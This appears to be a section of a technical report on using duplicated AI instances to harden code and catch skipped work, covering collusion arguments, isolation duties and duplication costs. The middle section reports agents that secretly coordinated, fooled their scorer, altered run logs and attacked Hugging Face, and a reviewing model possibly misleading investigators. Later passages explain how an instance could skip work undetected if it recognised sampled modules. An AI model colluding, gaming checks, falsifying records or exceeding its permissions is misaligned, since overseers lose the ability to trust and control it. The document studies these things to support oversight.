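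Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, doubts that such arrangements would hold. He argues that if 20 systems were much smarter than people and would all do better by cooperating, it would be overconfident to think people could get them to betray each other. He thinks the systems could predict how the others reason and cooperate with those likely to cooperate in return. Each would need something to gain, but they would not need similar goals. People could not join such an agreement because they could not predict the systems well enough.

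Drexler replied that dismissing a promising method would take something close to a theorem, not just a general appeal to smart entities. Yudkowsky did not expect a formal proof. He accepted that relatively weak systems might fail to cooperate, but questioned whether they could do enough to protect the world from stronger ones.

Drexler and Yudkowsky differ on at least four premises. Drexler thinks of AI systems as services that carry out limited tasks, while Yudkowsky's argument is about agents with preferences about the future. Drexler expects opposed roles to remove much of the gain from colluding, but Yudkowsky thinks giving two systems truly opposite goals would take far more control over training than developers have. They also disagree about how well systems could predict each other without communicating and how capable they will be compared with the people overseeing them.

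The premise about prediction matters most for today's models. Sinishaw and colleagues' results suggest that copies already have some ability to predict in simple games with a visible payoff table, but nobody has shown that they can use it to choose which accesses to leave open in real code. The premise about gains also matters, because an instance has no obvious use for an open access in a parser unless its training has given it a reason to skip the work. The argument about systems much smarter than people matters less, because hardening with today's models does not depend on controlling such systems, and Yudkowsky's concession covers weaker ones.

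Drexler's conditions are therefore a good guide to setting up an assignment, but four copies of one model are a poor example of what he proposes, because they are few and similar and can predict each other better than four unrelated systems could.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran cybersecurity tests with tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research and estimates that about 95% of the agents involved were instances of one internal research model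 and about 5% of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The incident shows isolation failing, but it does not show agents agreeing to skip work. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to complete by the permitted method, and they worked hard together to fool the program that would score them. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, so a payoff table that counts only an instance's own points would have predicted their behaviour badly.

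According to METR, some agents with identical tasks also formed teams with what they called their exact duplicates, and one agent passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget. Redundant assignment creates such duplicates on purpose. If A passed its notes to B and B relied on them, the two might find the same flaws and leave the same gaps. The organiser would then overestimate how often two independent runs agree, and a capture-recapture estimate of the total number of flaws would be too low.

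Nobody had told these agents to communicate. OpenAI believes the behaviour began as a side effect of training that allowed agents to work together. METR also noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense on their own. It suggests that instances of the same model working on similar tasks shared enough context to fill in the rest.

In a controlled setting, *Colosseum* (2026) gave two agents a secret channel without telling them to collude. The channel changed both their actions and the collusion score of their messages. An organiser should therefore look for such channels even if the assignment gives instances no reason to use them.

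OpenAI quotes some agents that called the attack unethical and refused to take part. But of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined. The refusals did not stop the attack, because it needed only some of the agents. Coordinating to skip hardening work is more fragile, because a single instance that does the work can expose it.

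OpenAI was slow to detect the coordination. In late May, one OpenAI team noticed an agent using a message board, but the leaders handling a security incident in early July did not know how much the agents were communicating. Repairs after that incident erased the messages, and by July 8 the agents had a new board. OpenAI says the monitoring system it now uses, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

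The incident is a poor guide to how often this would happen in ordinary work because its conditions were unusual. The main model was an internal one, the tasks involved attacking software, and some agents ran for days. OpenAI also found that using the standard ChatGPT setup and instructions could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure in this evaluation more than a hundredfold. A hardening assignment would probably be less extreme, but it can also involve long runs, difficult tasks and many instances of one model using the same services.

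METR had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, even though instances of that model had taken part. The model often accepted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators. This is another reason to have people or a different model family read the logs.

### Ordinary isolation duties

Most isolation is routine system administration. Each duty closes one route and leaves others open:

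| Duty | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate repositories | Instances reading or changing each other's code | Notes that an earlier run left in the common starting copy |
| Separate caches | Downloaded or compiled files passing from one instance to another | Shared services that supply the caches |
| Separate credentials | One instance opening another's workspace | Credentials that an instance finds elsewhere, and administrator accounts that cover every workspace |
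| Separate logs | Instances learning from each other's records | Altered records, if an instance can change its own log |
| No sight of another's output | Copying, and following another instance's choices | Hints in the organiser's answers, and earlier results that someone merged into the code |

Separate repositories are of little use if all the instances can write to the same package server, and separate credentials don't help if a shared service ignores them. The organiser should therefore list every service that more than one instance can reach, including test servers, package stores and the internet, and check whether one instance can leave anything there that another can read. Where possible, instances should have read-only access to these services.

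METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained altered records of what an agent had run, though all the cases it saw were small. The organiser should therefore keep logs where no instance can reach them, and record network traffic separately so that someone can compare the two.

After the incident, OpenAI began to separate its workloads more strictly, so that breaking into one service would not by itself give access to the internet or other internal networks. It also invested in continuously testing these barriers with simulated attacks. A smaller organiser can run a simpler check by placing a different harmless phrase in a comment in each private copy of the parser before the work starts, then later searching the other workspaces for each phrase. Finding B's phrase in A's files shows that the isolation has failed, but finding no phrases doesn't rule out communication,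 because the instances could have shared findings without copying the comment.

Running the instances at different times closes some communication routes, but only if the organiser clears every shared service between runs, because one instance can leave a message there for a later one. The organiser can also use separate runs to check for communication. If instances that run at the same time share many more gaps than instances of the same model that run weeks apart on freshly built systems, the organiser should suspect that they communicated.

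Isolated instances can't build on each other's findings. Isolation also doesn't make copies choose differently, which Ballestero and colleagues' models sometimes failed to do even when it was to their advantage. If the organiser wants four instances to start in four different files, assigning the files is safer than asking each instance to pick one that the others won't.

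## The cost of duplication and how much to duplicate

Besides any findings lost to isolation, the organiser pays for the extra runs, for matching up the results, and for people to review the differences. If k instances harden the same module, the extra cost is roughly

(k − 1)R + M + DH

Here R is the model cost of one run, M is the cost of matching the results, D is the number of differences a person has to settle, and H is the cost of settling one. Delay is an additional cost that is harder to price.

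### Why review can cost more than the extra runs

When instances search for flaws, the runs themselves are cheap. Corgea, a company that makes code-scanning software, quotes Anthropic's figure of under $20,000 for a thousand runs over the OpenBSD operating system, or less than $20 each.

Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026), in *HoF-Bench*, tested ten inexpensive models on 95 publicly known vulnerabilities in eight projects. Each model searched the relevant files four times. Four passes of the best model, GPT-5.6 Luna, cost $128 and found 65 of the vulnerabilities. (The researchers work with AISLE, a security company whose own AI tool had originally found all 95.)

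Matching is also cheap if a model does it. In the same study, an AI judge compared 645 findings with the known vulnerabilities for about $4, or less than a cent each, although nobody checked its verdicts by hand. Most of the model cost came from models re-examining findings before a person would see them. Replacing a single review with three reviews and a final decision raised the number of correct findings kept across all the models only from 974 to 1,007.

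Human review costs much more than the runs. Even after filtering, the models reported 3.4 to 4.1 findings for every known vulnerability they found. At that rate, finding GPT-5.6 Luna's 65 vulnerabilities would mean reviewing 220 to 270 findings. If a reviewer costs $100 an hour and needs half an hour for each finding, the review costs $11,000 to $13,000, or around a hundred times as much as the runs.

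Half an hour may be optimistic. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that when its model Claude Mythos Preview finds flaws in open-source software, reviewers reproduce each flaw, reassess its severity, check whether a fix already exists and write a detailed report for the maintainers. By May 2026, the model had reported 23,019 suspected flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six outside firms, had assessed 1,752 of those and judged 90.6% to be valid, so false reports were not the main cause of the backlog. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches, and high or critical flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

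The queue was still long nearly five months into the project. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 26,153 findings, of which 2,736 had reached Anthropic's public list and 202 were listed there as fixed. The list may be out of date, since Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes. Garrity also doubts that so many findings are valid, because the list contains more withdrawn and duplicate findings than fixed ones.

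Most of the delay in redundant assignment comes from waiting for reviewers. Instances can run at the same time, so a second one adds little delay, but every unsettled difference between their results has to wait for a reviewer. Eighteen of the flaws on Anthropic's list had already been patched by the time Anthropic reported them, so some of the work on them was wasted. If reviewers are already busy, more runs help very little.

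### The price of a second port of Bun

A rewrite uses far more of a model's time than a search does. According to Sumner, the port of Bun took 5.9 billion new input tokens, 72 billion input tokens cached from earlier requests, and 690 million output tokens. At Anthropic's prices for developers, this came to about $165,000, or 31 cents for each of the 535,496 lines of Zig.

That price includes two AI reviewers for every change but no second version of anything. A second port would presumably cost about $165,000 more, and porting a tenth of the files again would cost about $16,500. Sumner thinks three engineers would have taken about a year to do the port by hand. If each engineer costs $200,000 a year, two AI ports would cost a little over half as much as one by hand.

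The second port would also need supervision and disk space. Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the runs and correcting the instructions. Someone would have to do the same for the second port, and if one person corrects both, a mistaken correction can end up in both. A separate copy of the code for every instance would have filled the disk, so 64 instances shared four copies.

An organiser who duplicates only some of the files would have to fit the second versions into the finished port, because a single file won't compile without the rest. This limits how different their designs can be.

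Comparing the port with a second one would probably have caught some of the 19 known regressions and missed others. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In Zig, for example, a function call inside an assertion (a check that some condition holds) always runs. The port used a kind of assertion that Rust leaves out of release builds, so the call disappeared and part of the development server broke. Another instance translating line by line could easily make the same mistake. But a second instance would be unlikely to pick the same wrong placeholder for the number of filenames, so comparison would probably have exposed that regression.

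For rewrites, reviewing the differences between two instances' work may cost less than running the second instance. At 31 cents a line, hardening a 5,000-line parser costs $1,550 per instance. If the parser has 50 dangerous accesses and each instance independently misses a fifth of them, the two would differ on about 16. Reviewing those differences at $50 each would cost about $800.

### Duplicating a sample of the modules

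The organiser can also duplicate only some of the work. Suppose a random fraction q of the modules goes to k instances and the rest to one. Model cost then rises by q(k − 1). Let m be the number of modules in which the first instance skipped work, and d the probability that duplicating such a module reveals the skip. If this happens independently for each module,

P(at least one skip comes to light) = 1 − (1 − qd)^m

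With q = 0.1, d = 0.5 and m = 20, this is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. With two instances per duplicated module, the organiser pays only 10% more for model use. The result depends heavily on d:

| d | 5% duplicated | 10% duplicated | 20% duplicated | All duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | 64% | 88% | almost 100% |
| 0.2 | 18% | 33% | 56% | 99% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 10% | 18% | 64% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

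If the second instance is a copy that skips the same work 95% of the time, d is at most 0.05. An instance from another model family that does half of the skipped work can raise d to 0.5, provided the reviewer recognises that the difference means work was skipped. If both instances always skip the same modules, d is zero, and even duplicating all the work won't reveal the omissions.

The formula is too optimistic if d is uncertain. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the second family shares the whole disposition, making d zero, and a 50% chance that it has none of it, making d one. The average d is still 0.5, but the chance of noticing anything at q = 0.1 is 0.5 × (1 − 0.9^20) = 44% rather than 64%.

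For the same model cost, duplicating more modules once is better than duplicating fewer modules twice. Using two instances on 20% of the modules adds 20% to the cost, as does using three instances on 10%. If each extra instance has a 0.5 probability of revealing a skip, the first plan reveals at least one skip 88% of the time and the second 79%.

The sample also has to be unpredictable. If an instance could identify every duplicated module, it could do the full work on those and skip it elsewhere, and the chance of catching it would be zero. If it identifies 80% of them and does those properly, the chance of catching it falls from 64% to 18%. The organiser can prevent this by drawing the sample only after the first instance has delivered its work, though this adds some delay.

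Duplicating a sample of modules can reveal a pattern of skipping, but it leaves most of the skipped work undone. With 20 skipped modules, q = 0.1 and d = 0.5, the organiser duplicates two of them on average and recovers the work in one, leaving 19 unfinished. Duplicating every module would recover only ten. A sample is therefore most useful for finding where more work is needed. Once it reveals a skip, and a fresh instance of the first model has shown that the work was feasible, the organiser can give all modules of that kind to another model family.

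### Repeating one model or mixing several

A search may find no flaws only because it was unlucky. In *Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Simecek, Čadek and Buran (2026) ran 50 models ten times each on 50 known vulnerabilities. The best model found an average of 26.7 of them per run. The researchers calculated that getting at least an 80% chance of finding 45 or more would cost $41 by running that model repeatedly, but less than $1 with a mixture of cheap models.

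The study deliberately used vulnerabilities that models find in some runs and miss in others, so repetition was bound to help. The result doesn't cover flaws that every model always misses. The $40 saving also counts only the cost of running the models. It would pay for 24 minutes of a reviewer's time at $100 an hour, and checking a few extra false reports from the cheap models would take that long.

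The results of repeated runs also varied more than they would if every run independently had the same probability p of finding a flaw. The number of successes in n runs would then have a binomial distribution, with variance np(1 − p). The study instead fits a beta-binomial distribution, in which each combination of model and flaw has its own probability, drawn from a range around p and shared by all its runs. Some models are better or worse at a particular flaw than their general ability and the flaw's general difficulty would predict.

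A parameter κ measures how closely the probabilities cluster around p, with a higher value meaning less spread. In the usual form of the distribution, the variance is

np(1 − p) × (κ + n) / (κ + 1)

The study estimates κ at about 6.8, so the variance for ten runs is 16.8 / 7.8 = 2.15 times the binomial variance. *Benchmarks as Random Variables* (Buran and Čadek) found similar extra variation in competition mathematics and in tasks that require tools, so the effect isn't limited to security.

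This makes repetition less useful. At p = 0.5, ten independent runs would all miss a flaw 0.1% of the time. With κ at 6.8, ten runs of one model all miss it 1.8% of the time, because a model that draws a low probability of finding the flaw keeps that probability in every run. Different models draw separately, so ten of them with the same p would all miss the flaw 0.1% of the time, but only if nothing else links their misses. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, the misses were linked, and voting brought on average less than half of the gain expected from independent versions.

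In *HoF-Bench*, twelve passes split among three cheap models found 70 of the 95 vulnerabilities for $66, while GPT-5.6 Luna found 65 for $128. The mixture was still the better buy, but it cost about half as much as Luna, rather than a fortieth as in the earlier comparison. All these figures are for finding flaws, and a model that can find a flaw cheaply may not be able to rewrite the code around it.

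Doing more of the same work can also fail to increase the number of vulnerabilities found. Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* describes a test of Jazzer, a fuzzer for Java code. With three processor cores and 12 hours per target, Jazzer triggered eight of 54 vulnerabilities. With 50 cores and 24 hours, at a cost of $3,264, it again triggered eight. Adding AI agents that read the code, using the freely downloadable model GLM-5, raised the number to 35 at a cost of $392.

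### What isolation costs

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) compares separate agents with a group that could communicate. The separate agents each searched a different part of the code. The group, or swarm, consisted of 45 agents with the same instructions, a machine each and a shared forum. They looked for vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects and reviewed each other's findings, and another agent decided which were new and valid. With Mythos Preview, the results were:

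| | Separate agents | Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 6.5 million | 27 million |
| Vulnerabilities | 21 | 266 |
| Vulnerabilities per million tokens | 3.2 | 9.9 |
| Also found by the other method | 12 | 12 |

The swarm seems to have found three times as many vulnerabilities per token as the separate agents. PentesterLab (2026), in a newsletter about the experiment, attributes this to coordination, which let the agents specialise, share tools and decide where to look. But Anthropic had confined the separate agents to core directories, and about half of the swarm's vulnerabilities were outside them. Inside those directories, Anthropic found that the two methods used a similar number of tokens per vulnerability. Much of the swarm's advantage may therefore have come from being free to search anywhere, and an organiser can let isolated instances do that too. On these figures, isolating the instances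 loses between none and two thirds of the vulnerabilities that a swarm would find with the same number of tokens.

That range is rough because each of the separate agents had its own section, so the experiment does not show what several isolated agents would have found in the same section. The swarm also had about four times as many tokens.

The small overlap can also be used to estimate how many vulnerabilities the core directories contain. If about 133 of the swarm's vulnerabilities were there, the capture-recapture formula gives a total of 133 × 21 / 12, or about 230. The two methods together found about 142. The estimate is probably too low, since both methods would tend to find the easy flaws first.

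Communication can also lose findings. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents chose between two options. The facts they all shared pointed to the worse option, but each agent also held private facts that together pointed to the better one. Groups of the strongest model, Mythos 5, chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models only 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. If only C notices the parser's overflow, the group may overlook it when C discusses the code with A, B and D, whereas the union rule keeps it.

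A compromise is to run two teams of instances. The members of a team share notes and tools, but nothing passes between the teams, and the organiser compares their results as if each team were one instance. The disadvantage is that one mistaken note can make a whole team leave the same access open.

### Other ways to spend the money

Suppose an organiser has $16,500 to spend on checking a port the size of Bun, which has about 780,000 lines of Rust, and 20 files contain skipped work. The following figures are rough guesses, meant only for comparing the options. A person costs $100 an hour, reads 200 lines an hour and recognises half of the skipped work in what they read. Planting a flaw takes two hours. Reviewing a duplicate costs as much as producing it, so only half the money goes to extra runs.

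| Option | What $16,500 buys | Chance of noticing the skipping |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the same model | A second version of 5% of the files | 5%, if d = 0.05 |
| Second model family | A second version of 5% of the files | 40%, if d = 0.5 |
| Human audit | A person reads 4% of the code | 35% |
| Planted items | About 80 planted flaws | High if they are of the right kind and look real, low if the model recognises them |
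| Stronger model | An upgrade for 7% of the files, at 2.5 times the price | None by itself |

The second family and the human audit rank so closely that small changes to the guesses would reverse their order. The audit and the planted flaws still work if every model skips the same files, and the organiser can reuse the planted flaws to test every later instance.

A single run of a stronger model misses fewer flaws by accident, but it leaves no second set of results to compare. It can also be poor value. In Team Atlanta's test, leading models from 2025 triggered between 37 and 41 of the vulnerabilities for about $2,400 to $3,100, only two to six more than GLM-5 triggered for $392. Those extra vulnerabilities may be the most important ones, though.

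Whether to duplicate a particular module depends on what is at stake. Let r be the probability that the first instance left a serious flaw open, L the damage that the flaw would cause, and C the full cost of a duplicate, including review. Duplication pays if

r × d × L > C

For the 5,000-line parser, C is about $2,300. If r is 0.01 and d is 0.5, duplication is worthwhile when the damage would exceed $460,000. A flaw in a parser that opens files from strangers on millions of phones could easily cost that much, but the same flaw in a tool that only its developers run probably would not.

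Full duplication makes most sense where a single skipped item could be disastrous, as in code that handles untrusted files or checks digital signatures, because duplicating only a sample is unlikely to reveal the skip. With one skipped module, q = 0.1 and d = 0.5, the chance of finding it is 5%. If such code is in C, the organiser should also pay for some human audit. In Simecek and colleagues' study, all ten models missed the same 11 vulnerabilities when they had a briefing on the code. Nine of these were in C, and the shared misses included subtle errors in how the download tool curl checks certificates.

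Specifications are also worth duplicating in full. They are short, and one weak specification can undermine every proof that relies on it. Agarwal and colleagues allowed their models at most $2.50 per specification, so four versions cost less than a few minutes of a reviewer's time. Routine migrations need much less duplication. Where a complete list of call sites already shows which ones were missed, duplicating a small random sample is enough to test whether the replacements are good.
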